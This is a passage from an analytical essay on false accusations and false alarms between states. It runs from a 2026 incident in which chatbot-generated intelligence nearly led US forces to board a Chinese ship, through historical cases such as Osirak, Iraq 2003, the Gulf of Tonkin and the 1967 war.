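According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format.

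According to Gulf News' *False AI intel on nuclear cargo pushed US to brink of clash*, two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had played a part in it, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

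All of these accounts repeat CNN's without independently confirming it. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The case is therefore better evidence that the accusation had no sound basis than that the cargo was harmless. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Washington never put the charge to Beijing, so China could not answer it. The two governments had negotiated the search of the *Yinhe* in 1993, but the 2026 boarding would have been both the search and the punishment. If the cargo was harmless, American commanders would have learned of their mistake only after the boarding. Chinese officials who remembered the *Yinhe* would probably not have believed that the second false charge was an honest error either.

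Procedure also seems to have contributed little to the late discovery. US officials told CNN that the military had no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, and one source said the ship was not an isolated case. Several veteran intelligence officers said AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and younger analysts may trust it too readily.

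### Two tremors

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. A year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. American satellites had detected activity at the site, and some US officials thought the signal looked like an explosion. The State Department asked Moscow to explain, and the press reported the suspicion before the end of the month. Russia replied that it had not conducted a test and that the tremor was an earthquake.

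Seismologists outside government used records from several stations to place the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found a smaller tremor about four hours later that looked like an aftershock. In November, after a panel of outside experts had reviewed the evidence, the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the site, although American officials had earlier connected the two.

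The exchange never went beyond diplomatic questions, and Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. The US Senate had rejected it in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify a test ban in Russia and China, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. The false alarm may have added to those doubts.

A much fainter tremor led to a more serious charge on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. DiNanno said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting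 off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. According to Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*, he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and argued that Chinese and Russian testing gave Washington reason to take "parallel steps".

The rule China is accused of breaking is unsettled. China and the United States have signed the CTBT but not ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until they and seven other countries do. The major powers nevertheless observe moratoria on testing, the United States since 1992 and China since 1996. The CTBT doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Washington holds that any self-sustaining chain reaction breaks the ban, however small. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear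 tests* that China and Russia may read it as permitting small ones. China could therefore have done what Washington alleges and believe it complied with the ban.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the public evidence on 17 February. He cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, and said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He would not say whether the government had other intelligence.

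The CTBTO, which monitors the nuclear test ban, was more cautious than DiNanno. On the day of his speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) acknowledged in a second statement that there had been two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the network can identify tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The organisation said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from those data alone.

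NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that had also analysed the Kara Sea tremor, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be after an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. If the event was an explosion, NORSAR put its yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese institute JIIA.

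SWP makes the strongest public case for taking the charge seriously. It starts from the State Department's estimate of 10 tons and notes that decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A hidden test would then have had a true yield of 200 to 400 tons, more than the permitted experiments with chemical explosives would produce. The study also treats the second signal as a sign of decoupling, since a cavity may collapse seconds after a blast.

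Neither argument is very strong. The large yield follows only if China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the accusers need to show. Without decoupling, the same signal would come from a blast of about 10 tons or a small earthquake. The CTBTO's published positions for the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart, much too far for an explosion and the collapse of its own cavity, though the distance may be an error because a single station locates such weak events poorly.

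*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. It acknowledged that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving a visible trace, so the images did not settle whether a test took place. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) re-examined that day's seismic records because the official findings left open whether the network had missed a test or none had taken place.

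An innocent explanation is also possible. Analysts at PISM (2026), a Polish institute, noted that American intelligence might have mistaken a large conventional blast, or an experiment that stopped short of a chain reaction, for a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez suggested that China might have been studying how to detect other countries' hidden tests. The United States does similar research, and on 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The United States announced its blast, but a similar one at Lop Nur could easily look like cheating if China didn't announce it.

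When evidence is this weak, conclusions depend heavily on earlier suspicions. The State Department had already reported in 2019 that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. Suppose the recorded signal were three times as likely after a nuclear test as without one. An official who had put the chance of a test at 50% would raise it to 75%, while one who had started at 10% would raise it only to 25%.

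China called the charge completely groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Beijing had some reason to suspect a pretext. President Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he turned to China. A clause in the American moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, so a finding against China would be legally useful to anyone in Washington who wanted to test. But an honest accuser might have made the same speech. China has also done little to clear itself. SWP points out that it answered no calls for more transparency and, like Russia, had turned down a Biden administration invitation to visit the Nevada site.

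No quick exchange followed, partly because nuclear testing takes a long time to restart, which leaves time for diplomacy. SWP estimates that the United States would need six to ten months to prepare a basic test and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. A US delegation met Chinese officials in Geneva later in February, according to Newsday. Kommersant's *США ведут тайные переговоры с Китаем по контролю над ядерным оружием* (2026), a Russian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, described quiet talks in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, in which the Americans proposed radiation and seismic sensors and advance notice of missile launches. The next round was due in October.

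Retaliation in kind would also hurt the accuser. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so Chinese weapon designers would learn far more from a new round of testing than American designers would. An accuser in this position has a reason to be patient even if it is certain of its evidence.

Both countries still claim to observe their moratoria. In July 2026, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrated thirty years of Chinese restraint. But Lewis feared that talk of testing could escalate, because he saw no natural stopping point once countries began larger tests. The charge is unlikely to be settled soon. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by both the accuser and the accused, and neither has ratified it. Even then, according to JIIA, the member states, not the organisation, would make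 the final judgement on an event.

### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to bomb-making. In 1998, American intelligence agencies noticed thousands of workers digging a very large underground site at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. Some analysts thought it would hold a hidden reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. The suspicion reached the press in August. Two weeks later, North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and opponents of the agreement in Congress moved to cut funding for the fuel oil.

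The American government asked to see the site. North Korea denied the charge and demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks, the two sides agreed in March 1999 to let American inspectors in. Washington denied paying for access but promised more food aid at about the same time. In May, fourteen Americans walked through the site and found a large complex of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site, as built, was not suitable for a plutonium reactor or a reprocessing plant. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

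Nobody has shown that the site had a nuclear purpose. North Korea had had nine months to clear out anything incriminating, but the design of the tunnels was harder to change than their contents.

The visit saved the agreement for about three years. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to the bomb. Washington stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at Yongbyon, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the NPT. This time the accusers were at least partly right. North Korea had been acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan since the late 1990s, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges. The Americans may therefore have been right to suspect North Korea of cheating in 1998 even if they were wrong about the tunnel, because inspecting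 one site could not rule out violations elsewhere.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq belonged to the NPT, which permits reactors as long as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that no material goes into weapons. The IAEA had found no breach. Israel, which had not joined the treaty, said Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and cited Iraq's hostility, its uranium purchases and its refusal of a French offer of fuel less useful for a bomb. No inspection could have disproved this charge, because it was about what Iraq would do later.

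The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and could do little to Israel. It fired missiles at Israeli cities only ten years later, during the 1991 Gulf War and for other reasons. Iraq's main response was a secret programme to enrich uranium. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar led it after Saddam Hussein's government released him from detention in September 1981. Inspectors uncovered the programme's scale only after the Gulf War.

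The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article based largely on Iraqi sources, that the raid caused this programme. By her account, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm decision or a properly organised effort, and the attack produced both. It also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but ten years later the country was close to having a nuclear weapon. If she is right, Israel's punishment of Iraq helped cause the violation it was meant to prevent, as in the hypothetical case of Belmark's training run.

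Others dispute how much the raid changed. In the same issue of *International Security*, Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already wanted a bomb in the late 1970s. He hoped it would cancel out Israel's and free Iraq to fight a long conventional war. Defenders of the raid add that without it, Iraq might have had a weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the war easier. But the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb, because inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed any diversion of material.

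Much of this evidence is compatible. Saddam could have wanted a bomb for years and still have lacked a serious programme until Israel gave him a reason to fund one. The dispute is about what he would have done with an intact reactor, which archives cannot settle. It is clearer that the June 1981 raid moved Iraq's most worrying nuclear work out of the inspectors' sight, from a facility that foreigners visited regularly to one that they did not know about.

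### Iraq in 2003

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme affected how governments judged the country for the next twelve years. Western intelligence agencies had badly underestimated the programme before 1991, and their analysts did not want to repeat the mistake. Security Council Resolution 687 had required Iraq in 1991 to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq first hid much of what it had, then destroyed many weapons that summer without keeping proper records, and obstructed inspectors for years.

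By 2002, the United States and Britain were accusing Iraq of keeping stocks of chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included purchases of aluminium tubes, documents about uranium from Niger, and the testimony of an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological laboratories. Iraq denied the accusations and let inspectors back in that November. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but they did find that one type of Iraqi missile flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq began to destroy those missiles on 1 March 2003. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic and that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets.

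American and British forces invaded on 20 March, before the inspectors had finished their work. Iraq's army collapsed within weeks, so the state could not strike back, but an insurgency and a civil war followed, in which more than 100,000 Iraqis died. In 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Curveball later admitted that he had made up his story.

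The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 could use inspections to check whether it had banned weapons, but they lost patience with the inspections. When inspectors found nothing, these governments took it as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, and after 1991 that inference was not absurd. Iraq could not produce records it had never kept. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, so he had a motive to leave some doubt.

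In April 2003, North Korea's foreign ministry argued that the Iraq war had shown that accepting inspections did not prevent an attack, and that only a strong deterrent could. This may have been mostly a justification, since Pyongyang had other reasons for wanting a bomb. But other governments could easily draw the same lesson from an attack on a state that had let inspectors in.

### Comparing the seven cases

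| Case | What is known now | Did the accuser check before acting? | Could the accused hit back? | Did the restraint survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Disputed: no breach found, but Iraq had ambitions | No | Hardly | Partly: Iraq stayed in the treaty and cheated in secret |
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | False | After a blockade in all but name, before any use of force | Yes, though not easily in the Gulf | Yes |
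| Kara Sea, 1997 | False | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | False about the site | Yes | Yes, against South Korea and Japan | Until 2002, when a different charge ended it |
| Iraq, 2003 | False about weapons stocks, true about missile range | The United States and Britain invaded during the check | Hardly | No |
| Alleged Chinese test of 2020 | Unresolved | No full check is possible yet, and no punishment has followed | Yes | So far |
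| Chinese ship, 2026 | False, according to CNN's sources | Just before the boarding | Yes | Untested, since China was never accused |

None of these cases involved a rapid escalation spiral. The sequence in Iraq comes closest, but it took 22 years. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which was under inspection, and Iraq moved its nuclear work into hiding. The discovery of that work made Iraq's later denials hard to believe, and this disbelief contributed to a war over weapons that no longer existed. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and American politics after the attacks of September 2001 also contributed, probably more than the bombing did. Still, a wrong or premature punishment can do slow damage by leading the accused to conceal its activities and making the accuser more suspicious.

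The accusers used force only against Iraq, which could barely retaliate. With China, Russia and North Korea, they asked questions, negotiated a visit or called the operation off. Fear of counter-retaliation may have made them more careful, as it made people in the Nikiforakis experiments slower to punish. Seven cases can't establish this, and there are other explanations. For instance, the Kara Sea charge came from a tremor that any country with seismometers could examine, so the truth was likely to emerge quickly however strong Russia was.

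The 2026 ship incident shows the risk of relying on states to be cautious towards powerful rivals. China is far stronger than it was in 1993, yet American forces came closer to using force against its ship than they had with the *Yinhe*. The two governments argued for weeks in 1993 before anyone opened a container, whereas in 2026, by CNN's account, a false report set an armed operation in motion and caution nearly came too late.

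Governments settled charges about things an outsider could examine in full, such as the containers on a ship, the tunnels at one site or a tremor that several stations had recorded. Charges about a whole country, a leader's intentions or a faint event more than five years old were harder to settle. A rival's denial did little in any of the cases. Russia, China, North Korea and Iraq all issued true denials, but the accusers accepted none of these denials until they had evidence of their own.

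The accused governments gained little from being cleared. China received no apology in 1993, and Iraq's cooperation with inspectors did not prevent the invasion. North Korea gained the most, a promise of food aid, perhaps because it had bargained before opening the tunnels. A government that expects to gain nothing from a search has less reason to allow one.

### Charges that left no trace

These seven cases are not a fair sample. Most false charges are probably dropped before outsiders hear of them, when an analyst has second thoughts or a superior asks for better evidence. The public knows about the 2026 charge involving the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN months later.

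Famous cases can greatly overstate how often false accusations lead to action. Suppose governments make 40 false accusations, quietly drop 35 and act on five. If the public learns of all five actions but only one dropped charge, five of the six known cases will have led to action. A reader would infer a rate of 83%, when the real figure is 12.5%. Famous cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a false charge is to end in force.

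Some false charges are missing from the historical record because nobody exposed them. A government that punishes the wrong party has little interest in proving its own mistake, and a weak victim may be unable to prove it. Only the occupation of Iraq showed that its weapons stocks were gone, and the occupiers found the records that let historians argue seriously about Osirak. If Saddam's government had fallen without an occupation, many people would probably still believe the 2003 charge that Iraq had kept those weapons. Covert punishments leave even less evidence, since the victim may blame an accident and the attacker stays silent.

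Other false charges last for years without a crisis that draws attention to them. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit for years, partly because they had judged its tests by how shock waves travel under Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet site carries shock waves better, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. Most seismologists came to think the Soviet Union had broadly kept to the limit. According to SWP, mutual distrust and allegations of cheating kept the agreement from entering into force until 1990, and each country held about 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

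## Historical cases of attacks blamed on the wrong party, and false warnings

Governments spent weeks or years arguing over a ship, a tunnel and a faint tremor. After a bombing raid or a radar alarm, they have much less time, and people may already have died. Of six such incidents between 1940 and 1998, one helped widen the war in Vietnam, one helped start a war in the Middle East, two ended without any punishment, and two began when German bombs fell on the wrong city.

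### Accidents and decisions

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, objected to the idea that a war could happen by accident, because even if a meteor on a radar screen triggers an attack, somebody still has to decide to launch it. He therefore treated accidental war as a problem of deterrence. Ordinary deterrence makes starting a war look worse than staying at peace. After a false alarm, a frightened government may no longer believe that peace is possible, and may instead compare starting a war now with suffering a worse one if it waits. To deter that government, its rival has to make waiting look safe.

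Schelling thought that reciprocal fear could lead to war only if striking first brought a large advantage, so a government that could safely wait would also calm its rival. He distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Bombers on constant patrol may crash more often than bombers on the ground, but they would survive a surprise attack, so their government has less need to act on a doubtful alarm. If a force depends on fifteen minutes' warning, its commander must choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of the force.

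Schelling also considered how two governments could back down from an alarm. If both have put their forces on high alert, each is well placed to attack whichever side relaxes first, so they need a timetable for standing down together. He suggested keeping observers on standby whom either side could invite to look for themselves. After an accident, a government could immediately tell its rival that it knew the event was an accident, and ask the rival to take no action.

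His analysis fits a nuclear alert better than a reprisal. In most of the six cases, the responding government did not expect to lose its forces if it waited. Explaining why officials acted quickly anyway, or believed the alarm in the first place, requires looking at the organisations that produced the evidence.

### Why organisations produce false alarms and hide them

Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, searched formerly classified archives for close calls with American nuclear weapons. According to Purcell's review, the book compares two theories. High-reliability theorists think an organisation can run a dangerous technology safely if it has good training, backups and a habit of learning from mistakes. Normal-accident theorists think serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly.

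The evidence moved Sagan towards the second view, and the conference abstract *Limits of safety* gives his three reasons. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so they fail together. When one part of a tightly linked system fails, others quickly follow. The people who run the system also have their own interests, which limits what they learn from accidents.

Two false alarms occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them. A few days later, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Somebody had loaded a test tape simulating such an attack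 at the same moment that a satellite came into view.

Sagan found that some crashes of bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons were missing from the official histories. Commanders have reason not to record false alarms, because doing so may damage their careers and their service's budget. If a false alarm goes unrecorded, the next commander will think the warning system is more reliable than it is and will be more willing to act on its warnings.

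### Bombs on Freiburg

On 10 May 1940, the first day of Germany's attack in the west, aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg and killed 57 people, 22 of them children. The German news agency blamed the enemy and promised that Germany would answer every further planned raid on German civilians by sending five times as many aircraft to attack a British or French city.

*Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940* (Hoch, 1956), a study for the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, established that German aircraft had bombed Freiburg. Three bombers from the base at Landsberg had lost their formation in cloud over the Black Forest. The lieutenant in charge thought he had bombed an airfield in France, but he had landed too early for that, and his flying time fitted the distance from Freiburg. Mechanics had refastened the whistle on one unexploded bomb partly with screws. Armourers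 traced this repair to three German airfields, of which only Landsberg had sent out bombers that afternoon.

Almost everyone in the city assumed that the raiders were enemies, and this shaped what they believed they had seen. One witness claimed to have seen a pilot whose black moustache showed he was not German. But trained observers on a hill outside the city had recognised the aircraft and their German markings. At about five o'clock, the regional air command sent their report to the Luftwaffe's headquarters, with a note that the only French aircraft in the area could not have reached the city in time.

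Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, first said that he and his service had disgraced themselves, and he ordered an inquiry into the bomber crews. By evening his mood had changed, and he rubbed his hands when the radio blamed the enemy. A caller, apparently from the Propaganda Ministry, pressed the regional intelligence officer to leave open the possibility of French aircraft, but the officer refused. The technical expert identifying the bombs received fragments but none of the 25 unexploded bombs or their fuses, which carried the serial numbers. Göring's staff then stopped the legal proceedings against the crews.

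The charge was false, and at least some of the leaders who made it knew so within hours. Whether Hitler knew before the broadcast is less certain, because Hoch had only second-hand testimony about him. The German public sincerely believed the charge. Germany accused France even though France had deliberately avoided bombing Germany so as not to provide an excuse for reprisals.

The accusation did not start a spiral. Britain and France knew that they had not bombed Freiburg, and according to the German high command, the promised reprisals began only on 8 August. German leaders still used the story for years, blaming first the French and later the British. In 1943 the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, described Freiburg as the start of the bombing war. After the war, the British military writer J. F. C. Fuller also linked Freiburg to British raids. He cited an official's book, but Hoch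 found that it did not mention the city. The institute concluded that Freiburg was irrelevant to how unrestricted bombing began.

A second false charge then replaced the first. In December 1947, the state chancellery of Baden announced that Hitler had ordered the raid himself. Its evidence was a letter from General Franz Halder, a former chief of the army general staff, who had given his opinion privately and asked the recipients not to publish it. Hoch rejected this claim too.

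He compared the case with the sinking of the *Athenia*, a British liner that a German submarine sank by mistake on 3 September 1939. According to Admiral Raeder's testimony at Nuremberg, the navy denied responsibility in good faith because its records showed no such attack. The navy learned the truth when the submarine returned at the end of the month, but Hitler ordered secrecy, and German propagandists later accused Churchill of blowing up the ship. A government can therefore honestly deny a charge, later learn that it was guilty, and be too embarrassed to admit it.

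### Bombs on London

On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers missed their targets and hit London. The Past's *The Battle of Britain* calls this an accident that broke a tacit agreement to spare civilian targets. Unlike the Freiburg charge, the British accusation blamed the right side for a real violation, and could be wrong only about whether the attack was deliberate. The next night, British bombers attacked Berlin. After several more raids, Hitler promised on 4 September to wipe out British cities, and mass attacks on London began three days later.

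The sequence looks like one mistake echoing between two tit-for-tat players, but some dispute that the bombing was a mistake. An article on HistoryNet argues from Goebbels's diary that Nazi leaders had planned the London raid well in advance and already intended to bomb civilians. The diary passage it describes, about secret radio stations for propaganda against Britain, shows that they were preparing for a ruthless campaign, but not what orders the crews had that night.

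The agreement was also fragile before August. Britain had been bombing industrial targets in the Ruhr since mid-May, after the German attack on Rotterdam, and German bombs had hit the London suburb of Croydon on 15 August. Historians such as Richard Overy see the attack on London largely as a planned step towards an invasion. The stray bombs probably affected the timing and gave both governments a justification to offer their own public. It is much less likely that London would have escaped bombing without them.

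### The attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never happened

In 1964, the United States was secretly organising South Vietnamese commando raids on the North Vietnamese coast. American destroyers were collecting radio and radar signals in the same waters, partly to help the raiders, but the two operations had separate commanders who did not coordinate them. Raiders fired on two islands on the night of 30 July. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer *Maddox*.

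According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told President Johnson the next morning that the raid had undoubtedly led Hanoi to connect the two operations. If so, North Vietnam was retaliating against the *Maddox*, which had not taken part in the raid, although it was right that the same country was behind both operations. Johnson sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf*, warned of grave consequences if North Vietnam attacked again. The raiders struck North Vietnam again on the night of 3 August.

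The next day, American listening posts reported that North Vietnam was planning an operation at sea. That night was stormy, and one radar on each destroyer was out of order. For about three hours the crews reported torpedoes, lights and approaching boats, and fired more than 370 shells. A Navy pilot, James Stockdale, circled low overhead for more than ninety minutes and saw no boats. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, then sent a message that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and advised a complete evaluation before any further action.

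Herrick's warning reached Washington at 1:27 in the afternoon of 4 August. In a later message, he said he was certain the original ambush had been genuine but that the rest was confusing. Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, advised McNamara to hold the strike until they had definite evidence. Sharp and McNamara then decided that an intercepted message settled the matter, because in it the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two American aircraft and reported losses of their own. At 11:36 that night, about ten hours after Herrick's warning, Johnson went on television to announce air strikes, the first overt American military action against North Vietnam. On 7 August, Congress authorised him to take all necessary measures, with almost no opposition.

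Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* is an internal history for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It later showed that analysts had created the decisive message by joining two separate North Vietnamese messages into one translation. The first probably described the battle of 2 August, and the second described flashes that observers had seen from the coast. A field station had translated one phrase as the loss of two comrades, but the NSA's version changed this to two ships. The time on the message was only about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Clerks had to encrypt such messages by hand and relay them, so somebody must have written this one at or before the start of the supposed battle. Some analysts had doubts, but the message had arrived during the reported fighting, and they settled the question with what one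 of them recalled as a mental coin toss.

Other evidence also suggested that no attack took place on 4 August. The Americans had intercepted orders and tracking reports during the real attack on 2 August, but on 4 August they intercepted none of the communications that a naval battle produces. North Vietnam's last accurate fix on the destroyers was almost five hours old, and its navy was salvaging two boats damaged in the earlier fight. On 6 August, a North Vietnamese message summarised the fighting of 2 and 5 August and mentioned nothing in between.

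The failure fits Sagan's account of safeguards that share a weakness. The ships' crews expected an attack because of an intercept. NSA analysts then read another intercept as a battle report because of what the crews had said. Officials in Washington treated this second intercept as independent confirmation of the crews' reports, although each source had influenced the other. Later reviews did not correct the mistake. Pacific commands and a Defense Department team both confirmed the attack, and an official NSA chronology included only six of 59 relevant intelligence reports.

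Some veterans still maintain that an attack took place. An article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* (2010) cites crew members who believed they had seen the lights of small fast boats, and two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water. The destroyer's own account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 Aug 1964*, describes the crew tracking three fast contacts without confusing them. It attributes the long detection range to an atmospheric effect that can carry radar signals unusually far. These witnesses were probably sincere, but their accounts cannot explain the silence on the North Vietnamese radio, and the same atmospheric effect could have misled the radar operators.

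It is harder to settle whether the officials in Washington were sincere. The historian Edwin Moïse, whose book on the incident was the fullest before Hanyok's, thought that the administration had made an honest mistake. The army officer and historian H. R. McMaster accused Johnson and McNamara of deceiving Congress and the public to help Johnson win that year's election. The Naval Institute's article sides largely with McMaster and reports that Hanyok found falsified signals. Hanyok himself was more careful, writing that nobody had manufactured evidence but that individuals at the NSA had left out or misplaced whatever did not support the Navy's claim. The NSA's policy director accepted in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that the attack probably never happened, but he disputed the charge about how the agency had presented its evidence. Hanyok answered him in *A Response to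 "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

McNamara misled the Senate about the commando raids, which he knew had probably provoked the attack on 2 August. He could still have sincerely believed that the 4 August attack happened. Johnson soon had doubts about the second attack, and privately joked that the sailors had been shooting at flying fish.

According to HistoryNet, an official North Vietnamese history calls the second attack an American fabrication, as an innocent party might be expected to do. That autumn, North Vietnam began sending complete regular army units into the south. The war there was already growing, so historians cannot easily say how much the air strikes contributed.

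### The Israeli brigades that were not there

After the Suez War of 1956, United Nations troops stood on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel, and Israeli ships could use the Straits of Tiran, their route to the Red Sea. On 13 May 1967, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel had massed up to a dozen brigades near the Syrian border and was about to attack. Israel had not massed these troops, but the report was plausible because Israeli aircraft had shot down six Syrian fighters in April and Israeli leaders had publicly threatened Syria.

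President Nasser sent his army into the Sinai desert on 14 May 1967. On the same day, his chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Syria to check a Soviet report that Israeli brigades were massing near the Syrian border, and found no sign of them. Syrian aerial photographs showed nothing unusual either. Israel offered to take the Soviet ambassador to the border, but he declined. Egypt nevertheless asked the UN troops to leave, and on 22 May Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had said it would regard as grounds for war. On 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

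The false report started the crisis. Egypt had good evidence against it after a day or so but did not change course. Fawzi later wrote that he had come to doubt that the reported Israeli brigades were the main reason for the deployment. Nasser had other reasons to send his army into Sinai. Rival Arab governments had taunted him for hiding behind the UN troops, and the move made him popular. Once the army was there, he could not have withdrawn it over a mistaken report without humiliation.

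By early June, the brigades no longer mattered. Egypt's army was on Israel's border, and Israel had called up so many reservists that its economy could not support a long wait. The air force that struck first would have a huge advantage, which is a condition of Schelling's argument. Menachem Begin, who had been in Israel's cabinet in 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment had not proved that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had chosen to strike. Others who served in 1967 remembered a much more immediate danger.

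Historians also disagree about why the Soviet Union passed on the report. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argued in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007) that Moscow wanted to provoke Israel into a war that would let the Soviets act against Israel's nuclear programme. Galia Golan, a historian of Soviet policy, concluded that Moscow did not want a war and was trying to protect Syria by getting Egypt to deter Israel. Most historians are closer to Golan's view, which leaves open whether Soviet officials believed the report. Egypt received the accusation from a third party with interests of its own, and Israel had no chance to answer it before the Egyptian army moved.

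### Two alarms that went no further

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket looked on their screens like a missile from an American submarine, possibly the start of an attack meant to blind Russia's radars. Officers alerted President Yeltsin, who consulted his military commanders through the briefcase that lets a Russian president authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

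Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, often cited the incident to show how dangerous it was to keep missiles ready for immediate launch. Sceptics point out that the system worked, that Russian commanders saw only one rocket and relations with Washington were good, and that nobody has shown that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch. Russia also had submarines and mobile missiles that might have survived a first strike. If the same trace had appeared during a confrontation, Russian commanders would have had the same few minutes to decide and much more reason to fear an attack. The United States and Russia later agreed to share warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

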